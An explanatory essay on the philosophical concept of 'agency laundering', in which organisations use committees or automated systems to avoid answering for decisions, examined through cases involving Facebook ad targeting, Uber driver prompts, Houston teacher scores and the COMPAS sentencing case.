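# Agency laundering: using automated systems to avoid answering for decisions

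## What is agency laundering, and what makes it wrong?

Agency laundering is a way to avoid answering for a decision. The person responsible brings something else into the decision, such as a committee, a consultant or a piece of software, and its role in the result hides their own. People then ask about the committee or the software instead of asking the person why they did it. "Agency" here means someone's standing as the one who acts and has reasons for acting.

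The term comes from three philosophers, Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, who were writing about automated decision systems, such as software that scores criminal defendants, rates teachers or places advertisements. Most of the ethical writing on such systems dealt with the harm or discrimination that people might suffer from them. Rubel, Castro and Pham looked at the deployer, the person or organisation that uses a system in its decisions. The idea does not depend on computers, though, and their main example doesn't involve any.

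They developed the idea in stages. A short conference paper, *Agency Laundering and Algorithmic Decision Systems* (2019), based it on de jure power (what the rules entitle someone to do) and de facto power (what they can do in practice). A journal article from the same year, *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, replaced that basis with a theory of moral responsibility. Chapter 7 of their book *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), in the part titled *The Responsibilities of Agents*, repeats the article's definition with only the pronouns changed. The theory of responsibility has to come first because the definition uses its terms.

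### The drunken captain

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart told of a ship's captain who got drunk every night of a voyage and lost the ship with everyone aboard. Hart wanted to show how many things the word "responsible" can mean. Deborah Johnson, who quotes the passage in the encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, lists the four senses that Hart drew from it: role, causal, liability and capacity. Rubel and colleagues keep three of these as "facets" of responsibility and treat moral liability as what a person has when all three are present. (In their retelling the captain's employer pays for the loss. In Hart's own passage the courts hold the captain himself liable.)

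Role responsibility is a duty to foresee events in some area and to prevent bad outcomes there. The captain must watch for storms and rocks because he is the captain, and parents have a similar duty regarding their children's needs. The authors extend the idea to duties that people have simply as moral agents, such as handling heavy machinery with care or bargaining in good faith. The role must be morally justifiable, so a job in a criminal gang confers no role responsibility.

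Causal responsibility for an event means being a key part of its explanation. A proper explanation of the wreck has to include the captain's drinking. People can be causally responsible through omissions as well as actions.

Capacity responsibility concerns a person's mind and knowledge. If the captain drank because of extreme clinical anxiety, he would still have caused the wreck, but he might have lacked the capacity to be responsible for it. He might still bear some responsibility if his condition resulted from something he did earlier. People can also lack capacity because they had no access to the relevant facts, but facts they could reasonably have found out count as accessible, even if they didn't know them.

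Moral responsibility for an outcome requires all three, as cases that lack one of them show. Johnson describes a driver who runs a stop sign because of a heart attack. She caused the crash, but blaming her would be wrong because she had no control over what she did. A sober captain whose ship sinks through nothing he did or neglected had the duty and a sound mind, but he isn't morally responsible because he didn't cause the loss. The merchant who sold the drunken captain his rum was sane and played some part in causing the wreck, but he isn't morally responsible for it if he had no duty, general or special, to keep the ship safe.

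### Owing an account

The three facets determine who is responsible, but not what a responsible person has to do about it. The account draws on two strands of philosophy to explain that.

One account of responsibility begins with Peter Strawson's 1962 essay "Freedom and Resentment", which placed responsibility inside human relationships. We hold people responsible by resenting them, admiring them or feeling grateful to them, responses Strawson called reactive attitudes. We may resent a captain who wrecks his ship and admire one who brings it through a storm. If an autopilot brings the ship in, we can be impressed, baffled or glad, but respecting the autopilot would be a mistake. The philosopher Marina Oshana argued that this account is incomplete, because resenting someone cannot make that person responsible. When resentment is appropriate, it is because the person was already responsible.

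The other strand explains responsibility in terms of answerability. Angela Smith holds that to be responsible for something is to be "open, in principle, to demands for justification regarding that thing", and that blaming someone amounts to making such a demand. Oshana holds that people are responsible for their behaviour exactly when they ought to account for it by stating the beliefs or intentions behind it. Philosophers in this strand disagree over whether attributability, answerability and accountability are one thing or several. Rubel and colleagues take no side, because they need only the claim these philosophers share, that a responsible person owes an account of their actual reasons and intentions to people entitled to ask for it.

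An account in this sense need not be a good defence. The legal philosopher John Gardner, who starts from Hart and reaches a similar view, makes this point in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* (2008). For Gardner, the most basic kind of responsibility is the ability to explain oneself by offering justifications or excuses, and people exercise it even when their justification is poor. So people answer for a decision when they give their own reasons for it, even bad ones, but not when they give a committee's reasons instead.

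### Chair

The definition of agency laundering starts from a small example called Chair. At Cheese State University, department chairs control the curriculum. One chair and several colleagues want to get rid of "phlogiston studies", which they think is unimportant. (Phlogiston was the substance that early chemists believed burning things gave off.) The chair could do this alone, by removing courses, reassigning instructors and changing the degree requirements, but would then have to face the anger of the department's phlogistologists. So the chair hands curriculum decisions to a committee and fills it with people who want the subject gone, and the committee eliminates it. When the subject's supporters complain, the chair replies that the committee decided, even though the chair knew from the beginning what it would decide.

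Each condition of the definition matches one feature of this story. The chair has the power to change the curriculum and a duty to look after it, which means anticipating student demand, resources and trends in scholarship. The chair is therefore morally responsible for the curriculum, which is all that condition (1) requires.

The chair then gives the committee a real part in the outcome, even though the arrangement is a sham in another respect. The subject would not have disappeared in the way it did without the committee's work, so any honest explanation has to mention both the committee and the chair. This is the reason for condition (2).

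Setting up a committee also implies that its members are neutral, that they will weigh the evidence fairly and that they might do something the chair does not expect. The chair has made sure that none of this is true. Condition (3) covers this implication but, as worded, does not require it to be false, which matters below.

The case meets condition (4) because an apparently neutral body is the visible cause, which hides the chair's orchestration. It meets condition (5) because the chair, who seems to be looking after the curriculum as a chair should, never explains the plan to abolish the subject.

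Put generally, with A for the chair, B for the committee and X for the curriculum, an agent A launders their agency where:

1. A is morally responsible with respect to some domain, X;
2. A ensures that something else, B (a process, a person or some other entity), has some causal responsibility with respect to X;
3. A ascribes to B's actions, explicitly or implicitly, morally relevant qualities such as relevance, neutrality or reliability;
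4. in virtue of (2) and (3), A obscures the scope of A's own causal responsibility regarding X; and
5. in virtue of (4), A does not give an adequate account of those events in X for which A is morally responsible.

All five conditions must hold, and the words "in virtue of" require the failure to give an account to result from the other four. A chair who abolished the subject openly and then refused to discuss it would fail to give an account, but would not have laundered anything, because no committee would be hiding the chair's role. Similarly, Rubel and colleagues treat simply blaming the computer as a plain denial of responsibility. It becomes laundering only if the person has also given the computer a part in the outcome, credited it with qualities such as reliability and hidden their own part behind it. Hart's captain always maintained that exceptional winter storms had sunk his ship.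 This was a poor excuse but not laundering, because he had not given the storms a part in the outcome or credited them with any such qualities.

### Democratic Chair

Delegation is an ordinary part of running anything, so a definition that condemned all of it would be useless. A case called Democratic Chair therefore retells the story with one change. This chair also thinks phlogiston studies should go, and knows the subject has so few sympathisers that any full committee will have a majority against it. The chair delegates the decision out of a commitment to inclusive, democratic government of the department.

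Conditions (1) to (3) hold as before. The paper concedes that (4) plausibly holds too, since forming the committee may obscure the chair's part in deciding to review the subject at all. The two cases differ on condition (5). In both, members of the department will reasonably think that what the chair has to explain is why the committee was formed. In Chair they are mistaken, because that explanation leaves out the chair's actual purpose, which was to engineer a result. In Democratic Chair they are right, because the chair wanted the department to decide and can truthfully say so.

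Whether someone is laundering agency depends on whether the explanation that the arrangement invites people to accept is true. Foreseeing and wanting the result are not enough, since both chairs foresaw and wanted it. The truth of the explanation is hard to judge from outside, because the phlogistologists in the two departments might face much the same committee and the same vote. The paper's claim that forming the committee is the *only* thing the democratic chair has to account for is also a little hasty. If that chair's role in putting phlogiston on the agenda is obscured, colleagues could fairly ask about that too. The contrast between the chairs still holds if the democratic chair would answer them honestly.

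The earlier form of the account lacked condition (5). In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) published a condensed version that they note is closer to the conference paper, although it appeared after the journal article. In its example, a business owner expects to make more money by replacing older, better-paid employees with contractors. The owner hires a consultant, knowing what the consultant will recommend, then follows the recommendation and points to the report. The accompanying definition has four conditions: the owner has de facto and de jure authority over some action, gives the consultant de facto authority over it, attributes qualities such as neutrality to the consultant's conclusions, and thereby obscures the owner's own authority.

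The earlier definition does not require that anyone be denied an account they are owed. That makes it hard to clear the democratic chair of agency laundering, because the chair shared out real authority, presented the committee as fair and stepped out of view. The later definition can exclude sincere delegators. It also covers a whole domain rather than a single action, so people may have to answer for events in their area that they never individually chose. This suits automated systems better, because a deployer often makes no choice about the particular case that goes wrong.

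### Where the wrong lies

The five conditions describe the structure of laundering but do not by themselves show why it is wrong. Abolishing phlogiston studies might have been a bad decision, but the paper assumes that it was permissible. The chair also deceived colleagues by passing off a packed committee as neutral, and they have a claim to understand something so important to their working lives.

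They accept that the deception is wrong, but they think the more serious, underlying wrong is that the chair has escaped the central demand of responsibility. Colleagues cannot ask for the chair's reasons for ending the subject, because as far as they can tell the chair only had reasons for setting up a committee. They can question the chair about the committee indefinitely without reaching the decision that needs explaining. On this view, the defining feature of laundering is that it keeps other people from demanding an account of matters that legitimately concern them.

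Laundering can be wrong even when the decision itself was fine. Suppose the chair had excellent grounds for abolishing the subject because it had no students, no money and no worthwhile research. The chair could then have abolished it openly and wronged nobody. On the paper's account, even the scheming chair plausibly met every duty that the role imposed regarding the curriculum itself, except the duty to be open about one's own part in events, if the role includes one. The phlogistologists may have had no right to keep their subject, but they were still entitled to know who ended it and why, to argue with the actual reasons, and to resent or respect the chair for what the chair did.

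The argument relies heavily on Smith and Oshana's accountability view of responsibility, which Rubel and colleagues adopt more than they defend. Someone who thinks responsibility is fundamentally about deserving blame could conclude that a chair who had excellent grounds for a decision but lied about a committee did nothing wrong beyond the lie. The case for a "deeper" wrong therefore depends on how convincing the accountability view is.

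### The comparison with money laundering

People with more illegal cash than they can safely spend may mix it with the takings of a legitimate cash business, so that it looks like ordinary income. The chair does something comparable by mixing their own actions with a committee's.

The authors say they are not arguing by analogy, since decisions are not like cash, and their case against the chair does not depend on the comparison with money laundering. They take from the comparison only the idea that mixing can hide where something came from, and they leave aside other techniques, such as using shell companies to conceal who owns the money. In the article they insisted that "agency laundering" is a concept and a name, "not merely a metaphor", or at least no more of one than "money laundering", since criminals do not literally wash money either. In the book they grant that both phrases are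 metaphors and defend theirs as a way to give readers the gist before the full argument. This slight change of view makes little difference because the definition stayed the same.

The comparison with money laundering does help answer a reviewer's question about whether accountability, rather than agency, might sometimes be what is laundered. The reply was that criminals launder money to avoid accountability, and the chair likewise launders agency to avoid it.

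The comparison with money laundering misleads in another way. Illegal cash is dirty before anyone launders it, but there may have been nothing wrong with the chair's decision. Calling someone an agency launderer therefore doesn't in itself mean that they decided badly, or even that they meant to launder, a question the authors leave open. This matters when the authors apply their test to two companies, a school district and a court.

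## Which of the authors' real cases count as laundering, and which do not?

Rubel and colleagues find laundering at Facebook, in one of Uber's methods for getting drivers onto the road, and in the Houston school district. They find none in two of Uber's other practices or in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin criminal case. Nearly all of these findings depend on conditions (4) and (5), which concern obscuring one's own part and failing to give an account. The first three conditions are easy to meet, because anyone who uses software for a job they are responsible for gives the software a part in the result and implies that it is fit for the job.

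### Facebook's advertising categories

Facebook lets advertisers choose what kinds of people see their advertisements. In 2017 reporters from ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, followed up a tip about these choices. ProPublica's *Facebook enabled advertisers to reach Jew haters* reports that they found a category called "Jew hater" with 2,274 people in it. Facebook's software created categories for sale from whatever users typed under profile headings such as "field of study" and "employer", and no employee had written this one.

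The category was too small to buy alone, so the software suggested adding "Second Amendment", the gun-rights clause of the US Constitution, to raise the audience to 119,000. The reporters instead added other anti-Semitic and Nazi categories. They then added people interested in a far-right German party, who made up most of the final audience. Facebook approved the advertisement within 15 minutes. The reporters bought two more like it, spent $30 in all and reached 5,897 people.

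Rubel and colleagues hold that Facebook is responsible for advertising on a platform it controls, and more specifically for not helping racists find an audience. They reject the objection that Facebook's only duty is to be a neutral conduit between its members, because this case concerns the sale of advertisements, not messages between members, and Facebook already restricted both posts and advertisements under its own rules. By selling the categories with no human check, Facebook implied that they were relevant and acceptable. Rubel and colleagues argue, on conditions (4) and (5), that the software drew attention away from Facebook's decision to build such a system and save the labour of supervising it. People examined the algorithm but never received Facebook's reasons for running it that way.

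Their main evidence is a statement by Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, that the company "never intended or anticipated this functionality being used this way". They present it as showing a company reluctant to accept responsibility, but they cut her sentence short. According to DW's *Facebook says sorry for anti-Semitic ads* (2017), it continued, "and that is on us". In the longer excerpt in The Jewish Chronicle's *Facebook mea culpa over antisemitic ad categories*, Sandberg said that Facebook's failure to find the problem on its own was "also on us", that the company had missed the terms because people used them so rarely, and that it would add more human review.

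This makes Facebook a less clear case than Rubel and colleagues claim. Someone who accepts blame is not hiding behind an algorithm, and the reporters had put their questions to Facebook from the start. The best defence of the verdict is that accepting blame is different from giving reasons. Sandberg explained why Facebook had missed the categories, but not why it had chosen to sell them unchecked. That supports condition (5) more than condition (4), because Facebook's part was fairly clear by then. The company's first response fits the charge of laundering better. Facebook explained that algorithms had generated the categories, and a product director told ProPublica that there were "times where content is surfaced on our platform that violates our standards".

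Rubel and colleagues answer several other objections. They agree that users typed in the terms and that any advertiser who chose them would also be to blame, but argue that other people's guilt doesn't reduce Facebook's responsibility. They also take Facebook's promise to fix the problem as evidence that it could control it.

Another objection is that Facebook may have been merely negligent. They reply that it laundered "whatever degree of agency it had". Both how responsible Facebook was and how much agency it had to launder depend on what it could reasonably have found out. Sandberg's statement that nobody anticipated the misuse therefore doesn't settle the question, and the evidence on what Facebook could have discovered is mixed. A year earlier, ProPublica had shown that advertisers could hide housing advertisements from Black, Hispanic and Asian American users, so Facebook knew that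 its targeting tools were open to abuse. But ProPublica had also collected more than 29,000 advertising categories that year and found no anti-Semitic ones.

The hardest objection is about whether a company can be responsible at all. Perhaps no developer at Facebook meant to discriminate. Rubel and colleagues reply that the company's responsibility is spread across its employees, contractors and other stakeholders, and cannot be reduced to any one developer's. They cite Coeckelbergh and Wackers, who argue that organisations running complex systems have a duty to imagine what could go wrong. They add that people resent groups, sometimes rightly, and that groups seem to have reasons which others can ask for. They conclude that if this is wrong, and a company's responsibility is only that of its members, then those members have laundered their agency.

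That last step is too quick, because the people who designed the category tool may not be the people who spoke about it in public. No single person may have met all five conditions. The verdict therefore depends on companies themselves being responsible, which Rubel and colleagues make plausible but don't try to prove.

Facebook removed the categories and then disabled that part of its targeting system. In November 2017, according to Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017), it also temporarily stopped advertisers from excluding racial groups while it studied how they could misuse the feature.

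### Uber's prompts to drivers

Uber's app has several ways to keep drivers working. It tells drivers when they are close to a goal, such as earning $50 in a shift. It offers them the next ride before they have finished the current one, much as a video service starts the next episode. It also tells them when fares will probably "surge", such as on New Year's Eve, because many passengers will be competing for few drivers.

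All of these get people to drive somewhat more, but Rubel and colleagues find laundering only in the surge prompts. Conditions (1) to (3) hold in every case. Uber checks drivers' backgrounds, sets standards for their cars and settles disputes, so it has responsibilities regarding who drives and when, even though it describes itself as a technology company that connects drivers with riders. Its software plays a key part in determining who is on the road. Uber also presents its prompts as reliable, as neutral readings of the facts or as reflections of the driver's own goals.

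The cases differ first on condition (4). A driver who gets a goal reminder can see that Uber is encouraging them to carry on, even though the reminder exploits a quirk of psychology. A surge prompt looks like a forecast of outside conditions that Uber is only reacting to. Travis Kalanick, Uber's co-founder and former chief executive, described surge pricing this way: "We are not setting the price. The market is setting the price." But Uber decides what counts as a surge, builds the pay difference into its system and uses the prospect of higher pay to bring drivers out.

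Under condition (5), Uber's account of its goal reminders and queued rides leaves nothing out. A spokesperson told the *New York Times* that they are ways to encourage driving, which is Uber's actual reason. But Uber's talk of the market leaves out an effect of the surge prompts. Every driver who responds adds to the supply, and if enough respond, the surge disappears. A driver who follows a prompt to Times Square on New Year's Eve may get only an ordinary fare. Alex Rosenblat writes in *Uberland* that such drivers "feel tricked". Uber owes them an explanation of its own part, which was to attract drivers with the prospect of higher pay even though their arrival made that pay less likely.

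Critics of the goal reminders could reply that the app might influence drivers so strongly that their decisions to keep driving are no longer really their own. Rubel and colleagues concede that in such an extreme case Uber's part would be much greater than it appears, and an adequate account would have to say so. They consider milder prompts normal for an employer. They also rely rather heavily on the spokesperson's candour with a newspaper, although drivers are the people entitled to the account. The verdict probably still holds, because the reminders don't mislead drivers about who is sending them or what they are for.

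The evidence on surge pricing also has a weakness. Kalanick's remark was about surge pricing in general, not a reply to a driver who arrived too late for a surge, and the book takes it from an article on a different dispute, about whether Uber's map showed "phantom cars". But the case does not depend on the remark, because a forecast is misleading if it omits the forecaster's effect on the outcome. Uber could answer much of the complaint by warning drivers in the prompt that the surge may end if many of them respond.

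### Houston's teacher scores

A value-added model is a statistical method for estimating how much a teacher contributed to students' progress on standardised tests. The Houston school district used one called EVAAS, developed by the software company SAS. *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores* (Loewus, 2017) reports that value-added scores made up a significant part of teachers' evaluations from 2011–12 to 2015–16, and that the district could dismiss teachers based on those evaluations. *Algorithms and Autonomy* (Rubel, Castro and Pham) reports that the district had a goal of "exiting" 85% of the teachers whom EVAAS rated ineffective. In the first three years it removed between 20% and 25% of them.

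Teachers had no practical way to check their scores. SAS treated its method as a trade secret, and according to the legal research site Midpage, the district didn't audit the scores and conceded that teachers could not reproduce them. Each score also depended on all the others, so correcting a mistake about one teacher would have meant paying for the whole analysis again and could have changed every other teacher's result. The district therefore refused to make corrections.

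The district defended EVAAS as a reliable measure of student progress. Rubel and colleagues reply that students' progress is different from a teacher's contribution to it, and they cite a 2014 American Statistical Association statement on value-added models. Earlier in the book, in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) cite the statement's estimate that teachers explain somewhere between 1% and 14% of the variation in students' results, and its warning that the models' large standard errors make rankings of teachers unstable, even with several years of data.

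The warning about unstable rankings is the stronger evidence. According to Chapter 7, the percentages mean that teachers have only a marginal effect on scores, but the upper figure, 14%, isn't negligible. A factor that accounts for that much of the variance has a standard deviation more than a third as large as that of the scores. Teachers could therefore matter a good deal to students' results even though a model cannot reliably identify the good ones.

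Rubel and colleagues argue that the district met condition (4) by repeatedly citing EVAAS's supposed strength in measuring student progress. This obscured that the district was dismissing teachers over results they weren't responsible for. It also met condition (5), because it told teachers it was dismissing them for being ineffective, which was probably untrue given the flaws in EVAAS.

This has two problems. The district hardly hid its own part, since it adopted the policy openly and the teachers knew whom to sue. The district could also be wrong about a teacher and still give a true account of its reasons. If officials sincerely thought a low score showed poor teaching, then "your score was low" was their actual reason, and even a bad reason can serve as an account.

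A better argument for the verdict is that nobody could check the scores. If a teacher asked why the district considered her ineffective, officials could give her a number but could not explain how her work had produced it. The district had also chosen not to audit the scores or correct errors in them, and talk of a reliable measure made those choices easy to overlook. On this reading, Houston plausibly meets conditions (4) and (5), although the district obscured how little it had done to justify relying on the scores, not its own role in dismissing people.

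The Houston Federation of Teachers and seven teachers sued in 2014. In 2017 a federal court rejected their claim that using EVAAS was so irrational as to violate substantive due process, the constitutional limit on arbitrary government action. It allowed their procedural claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure that their scores were correct. Rubel and colleagues report this as a finding that the district had infringed the teachers' rights, but the court had not decided that.

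The two sides settled that October. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores while teachers cannot independently test or challenge those scores, according to AFT's *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the national teachers' union. American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports that the district also paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees and had already stopped using EVAAS.

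### State v. Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. Under the plea agreement, the judge could still consider the shooting charges at sentencing. The judge also received a report containing Loomis's scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from a person's criminal record and an interview. His scores were high on all three scales. The report included a warning that courts should not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long.

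At sentencing the judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, including his record under supervision, and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He imposed consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement. (The book wrongly gives a total of sixteen and a half years, close to the legal maximum of seventeen and a half.) Loomis appealed, partly because the company behind COMPAS kept its method secret and he could not challenge its accuracy.

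The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such tools. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote for the majority in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (Bradley, 2016) that judges may not use risk scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. They also may not treat a score as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Reports that include COMPAS scores must list the tool's limitations.

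Rubel and colleagues accept that conditions (1) to (3) plausibly hold. They find no laundering because the trial judge said that his own assessment led to a similar conclusion, and because the supreme court's rules prevent judges from using a score to distance themselves from a sentence. A judge who thought the case through but wrote only that he agreed with COMPAS would have laundered his agency, even if the sentence was right. (Rubel thanks Bradley in the book's acknowledgments for her mentorship, and says that her authorship of the opinion doesn't affect the analysis.)

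The supreme court made its rules after Loomis was sentenced, so they cannot show that his judge gave an adequate account. What the judge said at sentencing is better evidence. He gave reasons besides COMPAS and openly named COMPAS as one of his grounds. But at a later hearing on Loomis's challenge, he said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. Bradley accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the scores "little or no weight". That is hard to reconcile with the sentencing hearing, where the judge listed them among his reasons for ruling out probation.

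Rubel and colleagues admit that the judge may have been confabulating, that is, giving his own reasons for a conclusion he had really taken from COMPAS. They reply that this would obscure COMPAS's role, not the judge's, so it wouldn't meet condition (4), and the wording of the definition supports them.

Still, Loomis would be no better off for that. He would have a list of reasons that had not produced his sentence and no access to the one that had. The department members in Chair are wronged in the same way. Letting a score decide is also part of a judge's conduct, so a judge who hides the score's influence hides some of what he did. If the judge did confabulate, the definition excludes a case that its own rationale seems to cover. The verdict of "no laundering" may still be correct, but it gives Loomis much less assurance than it appears to.

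A judge who confabulates could also meet the requirement of independent reasons, because he or she would have a list of them ready. ProPublica's coverage of the ruling, in Urban Milwaukee's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor*, raised a related doubt about whether judges could easily follow the court's instructions once they had seen a high score. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who joined Bradley's opinion, wrote separately that judges should have to evaluate the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record. She added that the supreme court had struggled to understand COMPAS, and that neither side's lawyers could answer many of its questions. Her rule would require more than Bradley's, because judges would have to explain how they used the score as well as give other reasons for the sentence.

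The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. Rubel and colleagues still think Loomis was wronged, though not through laundering, even if he would have received the same sentence without the report. He had a claim to understand how COMPAS assessed him and to use that understanding in making his case, but he never got the chance.

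## Is it a distinct wrong, or a new name for a known one?

Several older ideas overlap with agency laundering. The best known is the responsibility gap, which Andreas Matthias described in 2004. He argued that when a machine keeps learning after it leaves the factory, and so changes the rules it acts on, nobody controls it well enough to be responsible for what it does. His examples include a lift that adapts to how people use it and strands an executive, a diagnostic program that wrongly finds lung cancer in many patients, and a robot toy that injures a child while learning its way around a new home.

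### The toy and the decision to sell it

Matthias asked who was responsible for the toy knocking the child over, whereas Rubel and colleagues ask about the decision to sell it. In their version, the manufacturer developed, marketed and sold the toy without fully testing whether it could injure a toddler. The manufacturer meets conditions (1) to (3) because it had a duty regarding the safety of its toys, gave the toy a part in whether children got hurt, and implied by selling the toy that it was safe for them. They find no laundering yet, because nothing obscures the manufacturer's part. But if the manufacturer says that the learning process was opaque and that it couldn't have anticipated the injury, they hold that it meets condition (4) and has laundered its agency. On their view, people can launder agency by claiming that there is a responsibility gap.

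They also treat condition (5) as met before the manufacturer has made any excuse, reasoning that it would be hard to give an adequate account of selling such a toy. This doesn't fit their definition, because a manufacturer that admitted skipping the tests to save money would have given its account, even if its reasons were bad.

The charge of laundering also risks being circular here. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether some responsibility gaps are real, and if some are, a manufacturer that points to one may be telling the truth. In their example the charge is fair, because a company that didn't test its toy properly can't credibly call the injury unforeseeable. But the missing tests are their addition to Matthias's story. Suppose the company had tested the toy for years in hundreds of homes, and the toy then did something that no reasonable test would have revealed. *Responsibility Gaps*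 (Da Silva 2024), a survey of the debate, mentions a similar case, self-driving cars that make errors their developers could not reasonably predict. Such a company would lack capacity responsibility for the injury, because it had no access to the relevant facts. "We could not have known" would be true, and calling it laundering would assume that no gap is real.

The company would still have to explain the sale. It knew that the toy's behaviour would change in ways it couldn't predict, and it can say why it thought that acceptable around small children. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes a European Commission report on driverless vehicles that distinguishes a culpability gap (nobody to blame for a harm) from an accountability gap (nobody to give a public account of it) and a compensation gap (nobody to pay for it). The toy could leave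 a culpability gap without leaving an accountability gap. The company launders its agency if it suggests that, because nobody is to blame for the injury, it has nothing to explain about the sale. This narrower argument doesn't beg the question, because it works whether or not the culpability gap is real.

Rubel and colleagues add two variations. In the first, which they call preemptive laundering, someone sets up a system specifically so that nobody can hold them to account. In the second, a public agency adopts a risk-scoring tool like COMPAS because its staff's own assessments were arbitrary, and it openly acknowledges the tool's biases. That agency resembles the democratic chair, because it has to explain its decision to use the tool and hasn't hidden that decision.

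### Do gaps exist, and are they always bad?

Several philosophers deny that there are any responsibility gaps. *The risks of autonomous machines* (Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, 2023) argues that a harm caused by a machine is either blameless or indirectly the fault of people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, 2024) calls the concept incoherent and says that it diverts attention from "control gaps", in which the control an agent exercises differs from the control it morally ought to have. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes dividing the concept into "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". *AI and Responsibility* (Kiener) takes the opposite view to Matthias and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility.

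If these critics are right, a company that cites a responsibility gap as an excuse is mistaken. This gives Rubel and colleagues only limited support, because people can be mistaken about responsibility without hiding anything. An epistemic gap fits their account better. If the term means that somebody is responsible but others can't tell who, or for what, then laundering is one way to create such a gap.

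A different reduction is more awkward for them. Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap created by AI comes down to one of two familiar problems. One is the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The other is whether groups can be responsible as groups. If the problem is many hands, there may be no single person who brought in the system, vouched for it and then failed to explain it. The Facebook case already raised this difficulty.

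Even so, someone usually decided how the many hands would work together. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) make this point about government offices in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*. They use "ethics sinks" to mean arrangements in which responsibility is lost once AI systems enter a bureaucracy. They argue that these sinks result from design decisions about the technology and the institution, so using AI doesn't require accepting them. Whoever made those decisions can be asked about them, much as the toy's manufacturer can be asked about the sale.

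Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps would be welcome, though most participants in this debate assume they would be bad. His argument is about tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and the one a person sets aside still has a claim on them afterwards. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients faces such a choice. People may persuade themselves that the choice isn't tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Handing it over usually moves the distress to another person, which Danaher compares to content moderators looking at traumatic material on behalf of everyone else on Facebook. Present-day machines don't suffer, so delegating to them causes less distress, but only if people then accept that neither the machine nor its user is responsible for how the machine resolved the choice.

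Danaher considers the objection that letting machines make tragic choices would excuse agency laundering. He replies that people arguably shouldn't have to bear responsibility for tragic choices, so someone who passes one to a machine isn't avoiding a responsibility as valuable as the one they bear for ordinary choices. He concedes that dishonest people would describe ordinary choices as tragic. Institutions should therefore discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it is tragic and whether a machine should make it. Social insurance funds could compensate anyone who suffers serious unexpected harm.

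This is a good reply to people who want to blame someone, but a weaker one to people who want reasons. Hospital managers who divide a budget between cancer drugs and dialysis may deserve no blame for any reasonable division, but the patients who lose out can still ask why. Open discussion in advance would give those patients part of an answer, and managers who delegated on that basis would resemble the democratic chair. But Danaher also thinks institutions might sometimes prefer an opaque system because it doesn't reveal how it weighs one claim against another. Managers who choose such a system when a clearer one is available are deciding what patients may know, and they owe reasons for that decision too.

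The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci, whom Danaher discusses, goes further and argues that the managers remain as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves. The charge of laundering requires only the weaker claim that they have a duty to account for the decision to delegate.

### Bias laundering, masking and moral outsourcing

The software developer Maciej Cegłowski had already used the word "laundering" at a conference in 2016, when he said that machine learning is "like money laundering for bias". Suppose police have patrolled Black neighbourhoods too heavily for years, and a program then uses the resulting arrest records to predict crime. The mathematics may be neutral, so the predictions can look neutral too if nobody examines the records.

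Rubel and colleagues say that their concept is broad enough to include bias laundering. This is true when a police department uses a program trained on biased records that the department itself made, because the program then hides the department's own conduct. It is less clear when the bias comes from elsewhere. A hospital might buy a tool that a company trained on other hospitals' records, and pass on a bias it did not help create. If the hospital truthfully explains why it bought the tool and how it checked it, it has laundered bias but not agency.

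Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst call it "masking" when someone deliberately uses data mining to discriminate and hides the intention. Masking could be part of laundering, but it requires a discriminatory purpose, which the scheming chair didn't have. Someone can also mask without meeting the other parts of the definition of laundering, such as crediting the system with morally relevant qualities.

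"Moral outsourcing", a term from the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, is looser than agency laundering. It means placing responsibility for ethical decisions on something external, often an algorithm, and it covers the general habit of blaming technology instead of the people who make or use it. One of her examples is anger at machines for taking jobs, when companies chose to replace their workers. Workers who blame the machines are outsourcing responsibility, but they aren't laundering agency, because they didn't bring in the machines and don't have to answer for them.

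Helen Nissenbaum described a related idea in 1996, when she listed the "computer as scapegoat" among four barriers to accountability. The others were the problem of many hands, the treatment of software bugs as unavoidable, and companies' ownership of software without liability for it. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) return to all four in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*. New names continue to appear. In an opinion piece in Undark (2026), a bioethicist warns that legal personhood for AI would formalise "responsibility laundering" by letting people blame the bot.

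So the general complaint is much older than the term "agency laundering". Rubel and colleagues added a more exact description of one version of it, in which the person who uses the system to avoid answering for a decision also vouched for the system and gave it a part in that decision.

### Human reviewers as cover

In all these examples, people hide behind a machine. Madeleine Elish described cases in which a person takes the blame for a machine's failure. She called that person a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the system by absorbing blame, as a car's crumple zone protects passengers by absorbing the force of a crash. With automated driving, for example, the blame may fall on the user, who typically had no say in the design, instead of on the companies that own and control the technology.

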